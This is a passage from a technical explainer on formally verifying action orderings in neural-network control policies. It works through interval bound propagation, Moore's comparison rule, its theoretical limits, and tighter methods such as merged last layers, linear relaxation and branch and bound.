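If the constant in y1 were 2.1 instead of 0.6, with the box and hidden neurons unchanged, the interval for y1 would be [2.1, 5.1]. The rule would then prove the property, because 2 < 2.1. The rule works only when there is a gap between the two intervals, and a large enough constant creates one.

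If both intervals have nonzero width, only one of the 13 positions, "before", gives "proved". "After" and the position where a = d both give "violated". The other ten are undecided.

### Touching endpoints and ties

When b = c, the proof still gives y'(x) ≤ b = c ≤ y''(x), so y' is never larger than y''. The outputs can be equal only at an input where y' reaches its upper bound and y'' reaches its lower bound, and there may be no such input. With a constant of 2 in the example network, the intervals are [−1, 2] and [2, 5], so the outputs could be equal only if both were 2. The output y0 equals 2 only at (1, 1), where y1 is 4. So y1 is larger everywhere, but the test b < c cannot prove it.

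Whether a possible tie matters depends on how the policy breaks ties. Suppose the policy takes the first of several equal maxima and must never choose action 0. If y0 and y1 are equal, it chooses action 0, so the verifier must show that b < c. If the forbidden action is instead action 1 and its rival is action 0, the policy chooses action 0 in a tie, so b ≤ c is enough. A verifier that always requires b < c is safe in both cases but leaves a few more boxes undecided.

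The test for violations involves a similar choice. Pore and colleagues use strict inequalities for both verdicts, so in the notation used here, the property is "violated" only if d < a. This is sound, but it can leave a region undecided. Suppose the output layer ends in a ReLU and both outputs are 0 throughout some region. Both intervals are then [0, 0], so neither b < c nor d < a is true. Splitting the region does not help, because every part of it gives [0, 0] again. The test d ≤ a detects the violation without splitting, because it shows that y'' is not larger than y', as the strict property requires.

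When b is below c by only a few units in the last digit, the proof also depends on outward rounding.

### More than two actions

For a policy with n actions, write l_i and u_i for the lower and upper bounds of output y_i. Applying the rule to each pair gives the following tests for a single ordering and for the "always" and "never" properties, where a rival is any other action:

| Property | Proved if | Violated if |
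|---|---|---|
| y_j > y_i | l_j > u_i | l_i ≥ u_j |
| Always choose j | l_j > u_i for every rival i | l_i ≥ u_j for at least one rival i |
| Never choose a | l_j > u_a for at least one rival j | l_a ≥ u_j for every rival j |

The test in the last row is sufficient but not necessary, since different outputs may exceed the one being tested in different parts of the box. Take a robot with one input x in [0, 1] and the scores 0.4 for forward, x for left and 1 − x for right. At every x, either x or 1 − x is at least 0.5, so the robot never drives forward. But the scores for left and right both have the interval [0, 1], and neither lower bound exceeds 0.4, so the verdict is "undecided".

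Cutting the box at x = 0.5 fixes this. Right scores at least 0.5 when x ≤ 0.5, and left scores at least 0.5 when x ≥ 0.5, so in each half a single output always scores higher than forward. It does not help to add a neuron that computes the maximum of left and right and compare its interval with 0.4. In interval arithmetic, the lower bound of a maximum is the larger of the two lower bounds, which is again 0, so this only repeats the test in the table.

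A rule can also forbid a set F of actions and permit the rest. Such a rule holds at a state if the highest permitted output is above every forbidden one. It might seem easier to look for a separate permitted rival for each forbidden action, but with intervals this makes no difference. If every forbidden output has some permitted rival whose lower bound is above its upper bound, then the permitted output with the largest lower bound beats all of them. The test is therefore a single comparison:

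(largest u_i among the forbidden actions) < (largest l_j among the permitted actions).

### What two published formulas leave open

The robotic arm's formula, y0 < [y1, …, y11], does not specify whether y0 must be below all eleven other outputs or at least one, and the wording in the 2021 paper by Corsi and colleagues also varies. The general description of ProVe says that one output is strictly lower than "the others", while the section on the arm says that it is lower than at least one of them.

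The two readings can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose that on some box y0 lies in [0.2, 0.3], one rival lies in [0.5, 0.6] and the other ten lie in [0, 0.1]. The arm never performs the forbidden rotation, because the rival in [0.5, 0.6] is always the largest output. The property is therefore proved on the box under the "at least one" reading, but violated at every point under the "all" reading. Only the "at least one" reading fits the stated purpose of keeping the arm from rotating past its limit.

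Marchesini and colleagues put lists on both sides. Their boat has seven actions, from strong right (y0) through straight ahead (y3) to strong left (y6). If there is an obstacle near on the left, the boat should go straight or turn right, which they formalise as

[y4, y5, y6] < [y0, y1, y2, y3].

Reading this as a statement about all pairs gives 12 comparisons, which together require far more than the sentence does. Suppose the scores from y0 to y6 are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The highest score is y3, so the boat goes straight, as it should. But weak left (0.5) outscores strong right (0.3), so the all-pairs version fails. The sentence requires only that the highest score belong to one of y0 to y3. This reading also fits the paper's introduction, which gives the example that the network must not select a certain action.

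Two further details matter when reusing these properties. An earlier section of the same paper numbers the steering actions in the opposite order, with y0 to y2 for left, and under that numbering the formula would forbid turning away from the obstacle. For obstacles on both sides, the property as worded requires the boat to go straight, but the formula also permits weak right and weak left. Anyone comparing violation rates between papers should first check which inequality the verifier evaluated.

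### The same test as a subtraction

The output y'' is larger than y' when y'' − y' is positive. Jaulin's *Interval Robotics* quotes a theorem credited to Moore: if the interval computed for a function on a box contains no negative number, the function is nowhere negative on that box. By the same argument, if the interval contains only positive numbers, the function is positive everywhere on the box.

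With the two output intervals already computed, the subtraction rule gives

[c, d] − [a, b] = [c − b, d − a].

Subtracting the intervals always gives the same verdict as comparing them. The lower end of the difference, c − b, is positive exactly when b < c, which is Moore's rule. The upper end, d − a, is zero or negative exactly when d ≤ a, which is the test for "violated". If the lower end is zero or negative and the upper end is positive, the verdict is "undecided".

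The subtraction does add a number that shows how far the bounds are from a proof. For the example network it gives

[0.6, 3.6] − [−1, 2] = [0.6 − 2, 3.6 + 1] = [−1.4, 4.6].

The lower bound is 1.4 below zero, and the two intervals overlap by the same amount, from 0.6 to 2. Equivalently, the rule proves the ordering if the distance between the centres is greater than the sum of the radii. Here the centres are 2.1 and 0.5, so the distance is 1.6, which is 1.4 less than the sum of the radii, 3.

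An extra output neuron for y1 − y0 would have the same interval, [−1.4, 4.6], if the verifier computed its bounds from the intervals for y1 and y0. This neuron can change the verdict only if the verifier bounds the difference directly, before reducing the two outputs to separate intervals.

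## Why can the comparison fail when the ordering holds?

In the example network, subtracting the output formulas gives y1 − y0 = 2·h2 + 0.6. Since h2 is never negative, y1 is larger by at least 0.6 at every input, but Moore's rule still returns "undecided". This kind of failure can have two causes. The computed bounds may be wider than the exact ranges, or the exact ranges may themselves overlap, and removing one cause does not remove the other.

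### Bounds wider than the exact range

The example network is small enough to find its exact output ranges by hand. On the box, x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 = x1 + x2. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, which gives y0 = 2·x2 and y1 = 2·x1 + 0.6. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, which gives y0 = x1 + x2 and y1 = x1 + x2 + 0.6. So y0 runs from 0 to 2 and y1 from 0.6 to 2.6. Interval propagation gave [−1, 2] and [0.6, 3.6], each too wide by 1.

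The extra width comes from the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two uses of the same variable as if they were independent. For example, when x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives x − x the interval [−1, 1], even though x − x is always 0.

The shared variables in the network are x1 and x2, which feed both hidden neurons. The bound y1 = 3.6 requires h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 together, but h1 is 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 is 1 only at (1, 0). The pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Interval propagation replaces this triangle with the rectangle [0, 2] × [0, 1], which has twice the area. The network cannot reach the bounds −1 and 3.6 because they come from the rectangle's corners (0, 1) and (2, 1), which lie outside the triangle.

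The extra width depends on how a network computes a function, not only on the function itself. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, show two networks that compute 1 − x on [0, 1]. Interval propagation bounds one at [0, 1.5] and the other at [0, 1], which is exact. Adding a ReLU to each output of the example network makes both intervals exact without changing any output value on this box. Passing y0 through a final ReLU shrinks its computed interval from [−1, 2] to [0, 2], and its values stay the same because y0 is never negative on the box. Replacing y1 with 2.6 − ReLU(2.6 − y1) gives [0.6, 2.6].

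### Exact ranges that overlap

The repair does not change the result, because [0, 2] and [0.6, 2.6] still overlap. The rule uses only the upper bound of y0 and the lower bound of y1, and both were already exact before the repair.

The comparison can fail because the highest y0 and the lowest y1 occur at different inputs. Here y0 reaches 2 at (1, 1), while y1 falls to 0.6 at (0, 0), so their exact ranges overlap. The same happens with the outputs x and x + 0.5. Corsi and colleagues sketched such a pair of output curves in their 2020 paper, one always below the other, to show that even perfect bounds can fail to establish an ordering.

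Loose bounds alone can make the comparison fail. Suppose the policy has a third action whose score y2 is always −0.5. The output y0 is never below 0, so y0 > y2 is true and the exact ranges do not overlap. But the computed lower bound of y0 is −1, so the rule cannot prove the ordering. The table gives the smallest lead of the larger output over the smaller one, calculated from the actual outputs, from their exact ranges, and from the computed bounds. The rule can prove the ordering only if the lead calculated from the ranges it compares is positive.

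| Ordering | Real smallest lead | From exact ranges | From computed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 > y0 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| y0 > y2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows a small classifier that is an example of the second row. Over the input box [−1, 1]², the correct output leads by at least 0.3, but the interval bounds allow the rival output to lead by as much as 0.6. The smallest boxes around the network's real outputs would be enough to prove that the correct output is larger.

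Overlapping exact ranges are probably common in Q-networks, because all actions tend to have high values in promising states and low values in bad ones. The scores then rise and fall together over a large box, so each range is wide even where the gaps between scores are small and steady.

### How the width grows with depth

The dependency problem gets worse with every layer. Mao and colleagues compare exact and computed widths for networks without activation functions, where both have simple formulas. If r is the vector of input radii, then

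exact output radius = |W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1| r,

computed output radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W_2| |W_1| r.

The exact formula multiplies the weight matrices first and takes absolute values at the end, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval propagation takes absolute values at each layer, which prevents this cancellation.

Without its ReLUs, the example network has the matrices

W_1 = [1, 1; 1, −1] and W_2 = [1, −1; 1, 1],

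where a semicolon separates the rows. The input x1 reaches y0 along two paths, through h1 with weight 1 and through h2 with weight −1. The two contributions cancel, so y0 does not depend on x1 at all and equals 2·x2. Interval propagation adds 1 and 1 instead. With input radii of 0.5, the exact radius of y0 is 1 and the computed radius is 2. Stacking ten copies of this pair of layers multiplies the exact width by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the computed width by 4¹⁰, about a million. The bounds are then 1,024 times too wide.

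Mao and colleagues call the ratio of exact to computed width the tightness. A tightness of 1 means that interval propagation is exact, and the pair of layers above has a tightness of 1/2. Two layers have a tightness of 1 on every box only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have weights of the same sign (or zero). In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, this condition lets us freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs for how each output responds to each input.

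Training usually starts with random weights, for which interval propagation gives output intervals much wider than the exact ones. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, the expected exact width is only about 0.056 times the expected propagated width. This ratio is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden neurons, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. For six such layers, it is below 0.0002 by a bound that Mao and colleagues derive.

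Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how fast the computed width grows in ReLU networks with random weights. On average, a layer with n inputs multiplies the width by (n/2) times the mean absolute weight, where the ½ reflects that a ReLU halves an interval's width on average. Under Xavier initialization, a common way of choosing the starting weights, this factor is √n/4. It is 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs but only 2 for a layer with 64, so the width grows much less in a small policy than in a large image classifier.

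Ordinary training does not make the bounds tight. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer image network against small worst-case disturbances of its inputs, without using interval bounds. They measured a tightness of 0.001, meaning the computed intervals were about a thousand times wider than necessary.

### How the width depends on the size of the box

A smaller box gives narrower bounds, but it does not necessarily reduce the ratio of their width to the exact width. For the part of the input region with x1 in [0.7, 0.9] and x2 in [0.2, 0.4], interval propagation through the example network gives [0.2, 1.0] for y0 and [1.8, 2.6] for y1, so the rule proves the ordering there. The exact ranges are [0.4, 0.8] and [2.0, 2.4]. The computed intervals are twice as wide as the exact ones, whereas on the full box they were 1.5 times as wide.

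On this small part both hidden sums stay positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the network behaves like the linear one above. Every width is then proportional to the size of the box, so halving the box halves both the exact and the computed widths. The tightness of 0.001 applies to this situation, because Mao and colleagues measured it for vanishingly small boxes. Splitting a region therefore helps by shortening every interval, not by making interval propagation more accurate relative to the exact range.

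On large boxes the bounds can be too loose to be useful. Corsi and colleagues used ten million samples to estimate the width of one output over the whole input region at 0.0091. The formal verifier Neurify gave bounds for that output with a width of 11, about 1,200 times as much. Two intervals this wide would separate only if their centres were more than 11 apart, even if each output varied by less than 0.01.

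A width taken from samples can be too small, so the true width may be larger than 0.0091 and the overestimate somewhat smaller than 1,200-fold. This is also a single measurement, so it is weak evidence about other networks. Neurify's bounds came much closer to the sampled width on smaller boxes, but Corsi and colleagues warn that computing time grows exponentially with repeated splitting.

### What no ReLU network can achieve

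Better-designed weights could avoid much of this width, but not all of it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit that applies even to three points on a line. The network has one input and one output, and the sign of the output is the label. The point 0 has the label +1, and the points −2 and 2 have the label −1. The requirement is that, for each of the three points and every radius ε below 1, the interval computed for [point − ε, point + ε] contains only numbers with the correct sign. No feed-forward ReLU network meets it, whatever its size or shape.

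The theorem also covers policies with two actions. Let the output be y1 − y0, whose sign shows which action the policy takes. Moore's rule amounts to subtracting the two intervals, and the subtraction is one more layer of the network. So if a policy should take action 1 near 0 and action 0 near −2 and 2, the rule will always fail to prove a true ordering on at least one of these intervals.

A network with two hidden neurons makes this concrete:

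f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This is 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them, as required. On [−ε, ε], each ReLU has the interval [0, ε], so interval arithmetic gives f the interval [1 − 2ε, 1], while the exact range is [1 − ε, 1]. For ε = 0.8 these are [−0.6, 1] and [0.2, 1]. The proof fails once ε reaches 0.5, because the calculation includes cases where both ReLUs are positive at once.

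Mirman and colleagues present their own network for the three intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. Its labels are correct, but interval propagation gives output bounds of [−1, 1] for all three, so the bounds do not determine the output's sign on any of them.

A steeper network does better. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use a step function built from two ReLUs, one inside the other, for which interval bounds are exact. One such step is

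s(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9)),

which is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 2 at x = 1.1 and stays there. The network 1 − s(x) − s(−x) has the correct sign on all three intervals, and interval propagation proves this for every radius below 0.95. Still steeper steps bring the limit closer to 1 without ever reaching it.

The proof of the theorem shows why. The output must be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value at every point of a non-empty compact set, such as {−1, 1}, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around that set has that value in its computed interval. For {−1, 1}, that box is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose computed bounds contain 0. Some interval [−ε, ε] with ε < 1 contains [a, b], so its computed bounds contain those of [a, b],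 including 0. Interval propagation therefore cannot prove the sign of the output at radius ε.

The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose such a network must output exactly −1 and +1 in alternation at points spaced 2 apart. For any 0 < α ≤ 1, once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval propagation can't prove that any such network has the correct sign within a distance α of every point. For α = 0.1 this means 25 points, although the intervals around them are 1.8 apart. Some one-hidden-layer networks do have the correct sign on all these intervals, but interval propagation can't prove it.

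### Networks with tight intervals do exist

Two years before the limit theorem, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a result that seems to contradict it. For any continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the region, the two ends of the computed interval are within δ of the lowest and highest values of f on that box. They build the network by cutting the function into thin horizontal slices and computing each slice separately. A final ReLU limits each slice to its own height, so its error cannot exceed that height, and only four slices can contribute to the error on any one box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the theorem to most other activation functions in use, including sigmoid and tanh.

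The two theorems are compatible because of the tolerance δ. For the three labelled points, the lowest value of the output on [−ε, ε] approaches 0 as ε approaches 1. Once that value is smaller than δ, an error of δ is enough to make the sign impossible to determine. We can therefore prove a safety rule on a suitable network if the rule stops well short of the point where the policy changes its action, but we may not be able to if it extends right up to that point.

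The approximation theorem also doesn't help when the exact ranges overlap. If we applied it to the two outputs of the example network separately, it would give a new network with intervals close to [0, 2] and [0.6, 2.6], and Moore's rule would still return "undecided". If we applied it to the function y1 − y0 instead, it would give an interval close to [0.6, 2.6], which is enough to prove that y1 is larger.

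The theorem does not guarantee that an already trained policy can be verified. Baader and colleagues point out that if the trained network is satisfactory, another network exists that is about as accurate and much easier to verify. But a proof about that second network does not apply to the first, so the engineer would have to build and deploy the second one instead. The known constructions are exponential in size because they rely on a grid over the input region. With four inputs and a spacing of 0.01, the grid already has about 104 million points.

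Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, there is no efficient general way to turn a trained network into one with tight intervals. This follows because *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* proves that, under the same assumption, estimating the range of a given network is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems. The proof applies to networks with outputs between 0 and 1 and any tolerance below ½. (At ½ the task is trivial, because guessing ½ for both ends is always close enough.)

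The limit theorem guarantees that some true statement is unprovable, but a trained policy's safety rule may be a different statement, on a box where the intervals separate easily. The only way to find out is to compute the bounds. An "undecided" verdict is weak evidence of a fault. Mirman and colleagues note that for normally trained image classifiers, interval-style methods verify only a small percentage of the images that no known attack can cause to be misclassified.

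### Do tighter relaxations escape these limits?

Relaxations that keep more of the dependence between neurons can give exact bounds for more functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues studied which piecewise linear functions can be computed by some ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box. With intervals, such a network exists for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, but not for some convex ones, such as |x|. With linear relaxations, one exists for the convex functions too.

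With two or more inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately fails on max(x, y). This is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases when x or y grows, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range on that box. The failure matters for policies because a rule of the form "never choose action a" involves the maximum of the other outputs.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that considering many neurons jointly does not remove the limit. They studied an idealised method that computes, for each layer, the smallest convex set containing everything the layer can do. In one example, the network has two hidden values, u1 and u2, and outputs |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The hidden values can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set containing the first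 two points also contains the midpoint, where the output would be 0. The real minimum is 1, so the lower bound is too low by at least 1, and scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Handling several layers together does not help in general, because any method of this kind that covers only a fixed fraction of the layers fails on some network.

These results again concern the worst network, and the example network is not one of the bad cases. Its reachable pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle, which is already convex, so the idealised method would find the exact ranges [0, 2] and [0.6, 2.6]. Moore's rule still could not rank them because they overlap.

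## What is gained by bounding the difference between two outputs?

Moore's rule reduces each output to an interval before comparing them, which discards the dependence between the two outputs. A verifier can instead subtract the two formulas first and bound the result. In the example network, h1 cancels, so y1 − y0 is 2·h2 + 0.6. Interval propagation bounds h2 by [0, 1], so the difference lies in [0.6, 2.6]. The lower bound is positive, which proves that y1 is larger than y0 at every point of the box. With the same bounds on the hidden neurons, Moore's rule could not prove this, because the lower bound of y1 was 1.4 below the upper bound of y0.

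### Merging the subtraction into the last layer

This works for any network whose last layer has no activation function. Each output is then a weighted sum of the last hidden values, y_j = w_j·h + b_j, where w_j is the row of weights that belongs to output j. The difference of two outputs is

y_j − y_i = (w_j − w_i)·h + (b_j − b_i),

which is again a weighted sum of the same hidden values. The verifier subtracts one row of weights from the other, once, and propagates intervals to this new neuron instead of to the two outputs.

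Gowal and colleagues used this step for image classifiers in 2018 and called it "elision of the last layer". They write a requirement as c·y + d ≤ 0, where c is a vector and d is a number, and combine c with the last weight matrix before computing any bounds. To certify a label, they bound every other label's score minus the correct label's score.

The verifier can ignore a tanh or sigmoid function applied to both outputs after the last layer, just as it can ignore a softmax. A final ReLU, however, turns scores of −1 and −2 both into 0, so a positive difference before the ReLU proves a strict ordering after it only if the larger score is also positive.

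The merged bound is never worse than Moore's rule on the same hidden bounds. Let l_j be the lower bound of y_j, u_i the upper bound of y_i, and h* the point in the hidden box where y_j − y_i is smallest. At h*, y_j is at least l_j and y_i is at most u_i, so the merged lower bound, which is the difference at h*, is at least l_j − u_i. Moore's rule proves that y_j is larger only when l_j − u_i is positive, and then the merged lower bound is positive too. The same argument at the point where y_j − y_i is largest shows that the merged bound also finds every violation that Moore's rule finds.

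The size of the gain depends on the weights. Both methods give the difference the same centre, but a hidden neuron k with radius r_k adds (|w_jk| + |w_ik|)·r_k to the difference's radius when the intervals are separate and only |w_jk − w_ik|·r_k when the rows are merged. Merging therefore reduces the radius by 2·min(|w_jk|, |w_ik|)·r_k if the two weights have the same sign, and has no effect if they have opposite signs or one of them is zero. In the example network, h1 has weights 1 and 1 and radius 1, so merging reduces its contribution by 2, while h2 has weights −1 and 1, so its contribution is unchanged. The lower bound therefore rises by 2, from −1.4 to 0.6.

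Merging should thus help most where hidden neurons push all the outputs in the same direction. Q-networks are plausible candidates, since their scores tend to rise and fall together. The published evidence comes from networks trained to have tight interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that merging gave these networks a small but consistent improvement, mainly when their capacity was limited. The training had probably left little slack in the bounds for merging to remove, so the result is weak evidence about a policy trained only for reward.

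### Rules about several actions

"Always choose action j" takes one merged neuron for each rival, which is one fewer than the original last layer had.

For "never choose action a", merged rows let a verifier compare a with a mixture of rivals. This helps with the robot that scores 0.4 for forward, x for left and 1 − x for right, where no single rival always beats forward. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, and

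(x + (1 − x))/2 − 0.4 = 0.1.

If the network computes both scores from a single hidden value x, then x cancels when one output row is subtracted from the other, and a single interval pass proves the rule without splitting the input box. This works only if one fixed weighted average of the other actions' scores is higher than the forbidden action's score everywhere in the box.

Bounding differences also changes how to verify a rule that forbids several actions. With separate intervals, one permitted action was enough to rule out all the forbidden ones, but with differences, each forbidden action may need a different permitted action that scores higher. Suppose the forbidden scores are x and 1 − x, and the permitted scores are x + 0.5 and 1.5 − x. Each permitted score is 0.5 above one of the forbidden scores at every x, but neither is above both at every x. The rule still holds because the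 highest permitted score at any input is above both forbidden scores.

### A network on which merging gains nothing

Keep the two hidden neurons and the box, and change the outputs to

y0 = h2 and y1 = h1 + 0.1.

The property is still that y1 is larger than y0. The difference y1 − y0 is h1 − h2 + 0.1. This equals 2·x2 + 0.1 where x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 + 0.1 elsewhere, so it is never below 0.1 and the property is true.

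The merged bound does not prove that the difference is positive. With h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1], the lower bound of the difference is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. Moore's rule gives the same number, because each hidden neuron feeds only one output and no terms cancel. The difference equals −0.9 at the corner (0, 1) of the hidden box, so no method can get a tighter lower bound from the box alone. No input reaches that corner, but ruling it out requires information about how h1 and h2 depend on the inputs.

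### Symbolic intervals

One way to keep track of it is to store each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs and convert them to numbers as late as possible. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, does this. Liu and colleagues describe its symbolic intervals as a pair of matrices for each layer, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper.

A ReLU makes this easy or hard depending on the sign of the incoming sum. If the sum is never negative on the box, the ReLU changes nothing and the linear functions pass through. If it is never positive, the neuron is 0. On the lower right quarter of the box, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5], neither hidden sum of the second network is ever negative. The symbolic difference is then

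(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.1 = 2·x2 + 0.1,

with the exact range [0.1, 1.1], which proves the property there. Plain intervals with a merged last layer give [−0.4, 1.6] on the same quarter and prove nothing.

On the full box, x1 − x2 runs from −1 to 1, so the second ReLU can be on or off. ReluVal then bounds that neuron's output by the constants 0 and 1, which discards its dependence on x1 and x2. The lower bound is the smallest value of x1 + x2 − 1 + 0.1, which is −0.9 again. Symbolic intervals therefore work best on boxes small enough that most ReLUs are always on or always off, and ReluVal combines them with splitting. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced ReluVal, reports that the tool ran 200 times faster on average than the best solver-based methods of the time.

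### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence even when the sign is open. If the incoming sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h2, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The first neuron is exactly x1 + x2 on this box. To bound the difference from below, the verifier replaces h2, which has a minus sign, with its upper line:

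y1 − y0 ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + 0.1 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.4.

The right-hand side is smallest at (0, 0), where it is −0.4. This is 0.5 higher than the interval bound, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove which output is larger. At (0, 0) the upper line bounds h2 by 0.5, although h2 is actually 0 there.

Deeper networks require the same replacement at each layer, working backwards from the difference until only the inputs remain. Each neuron is replaced by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this kind. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, uses such lines within symbolic intervals.

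These tools differ mainly in the slope α of the lower line, which can decide whether the proof succeeds. In the first example network the difference is 2·h2 + 0.6, so the lower line gives it a lower bound of 0.6 − 2α. A slope of 0 gives 0.6, which is enough for a proof. Neurify's lower line is parallel to the upper one, so its slope here is ½ and the bound is −0.4. A slope of 1 gives −1.4, which is as bad as Moore's rule. A relaxation can therefore do worse than plain intervals if its lines are poorly suited to the property.

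α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound whenever the search stops. Adjusting the slopes does not help with the second network, because its lower bound uses only the upper line.

Bounding the difference this way takes more computation than interval propagation. The networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which makes 13,000 weights without the biases. An interval pass takes about 26,000 multiplications. Bounding every hidden neuron by substituting back to the inputs takes about 2.6 million, a hundred times as many. A compromise is to get l and u for the hidden neurons from interval propagation and substitute back only for the difference, which adds about 13,000 multiplications to the interval pass. On the second network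 this already gives −0.4, because intervals are exact for its first layer of sums.

### Branch and bound

The remaining gap comes entirely from not knowing the sign of x1 − x2, so the verifier can handle each sign separately. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and the difference is 2·x2 + 0.1. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and the difference is x1 + x2 + 0.1. Both are at least 0.1, which proves the property with the exact bound.

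Branch and bound repeats this step. It picks a neuron whose sign is undetermined, creates one subproblem for each sign, and bounds both. It drops the subproblems it has proved and splits the others again. Once every neuron in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there and a linear program can decide the question, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. With k undetermined neurons there can be 2^k subproblems, and the method is practical only because good bounds eliminate most branches early.

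Splitting on a neuron differs from cutting the input box. The cut above runs along the diagonal x1 = x2, and no finite number of smaller boxes reproduces it. In exchange, the verifier has to carry the condition x1 ≥ x2 along with the box. The first network shows what happens if it does not. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the difference there is 2(x1 − x2) + 0.6, and its minimum over the whole box is −1.4, at the point (0, 1), which does not even belong to this case. A refinement called β-CROWN brings the condition back in. Since x1 − x2 is not negative in this case, subtracting β(x1 − x2) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so

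2(x1 − x2) + 0.6 ≥ (2 − β)(x1 − x2) + 0.6.

With β = 2, the right-hand side is 0.6 everywhere. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises slopes and multipliers like these and combines them with branch and bound.

The table gives the lower bound that each method finds for y1 − y0 on the full box. A positive number is a proof.

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's rule on separate intervals | −1.4 | −0.9 |
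| Intervals with a merged last layer | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Symbolic intervals as in ReluVal | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Relaxation and a split on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

### Could earlier tools compare outputs?

Corsi and colleagues justified ProVe partly by arguing that earlier verifiers, which bound one output at a time, could not verify which output is larger. They were right about separate intervals but overstated the tools' limits.

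ReluVal accepts any polytope as the set of allowed outputs, according to Liu and colleagues, and the condition y1 ≥ y0 describes a simple polytope. *Reluplex* had already checked output orderings as part of the ten original ACAS Xu properties. The clearest counterevidence is in the 2021 paper itself, whose table of running times includes Neurify's times on fifteen standard ACAS Xu properties, a set that grew out of those ten.

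Checking an ordering adds little overhead, although Corsi and colleagues object that modifying the network by hand for the older tools adds some. To check that "strong right has the lowest score", one replaces the five outputs with four merged neurons, which requires subtracting the rows only once.

The complaint about manual work is more justified. Competition files in the standard format VNN-LIB could express comparisons between two outputs from early on, but the format's first version lacked linear arithmetic (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Users therefore had to build the average of two scores, as in the robot example, into the network itself. The designers of one benchmark, an aircraft taxiing controller, added a connection and a linear layer for a similar reason. Version 2.0, released in 2026,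 removes this restriction.

The Verona group also argued for plain intervals because they are easy to run in parallel and accept any monotone activation function. The group claimed that symbolic and relaxed bounds need piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. The advantage in parallelism was debatable even then, since *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had described ReluVal's interval approach as easy to parallelise, at least compared with constraint solvers. Neither advantage is now unique to plain intervals, because the current α,β-CROWN runs its linear bounds on GPUs and handles tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions.

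More importantly, the argument supports plain intervals, not Moore's rule. A last layer merged to compute the difference between the two outputs runs on the same GPU code and accepts the same activation functions in the hidden layers. It takes no more computation and proves every comparison that Moore's rule proves. For a policy with a linear last layer, there is therefore no technical reason to compare two separate intervals.

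### How current verifiers perform

The annual VNN-COMP competition best shows what these methods can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the competition's files describe a counterexample to the property, not the property itself. For "never choose action a", the file describes an input at which y_a is at least as high as every rival output, and the property holds if the tool proves that no such input exists. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

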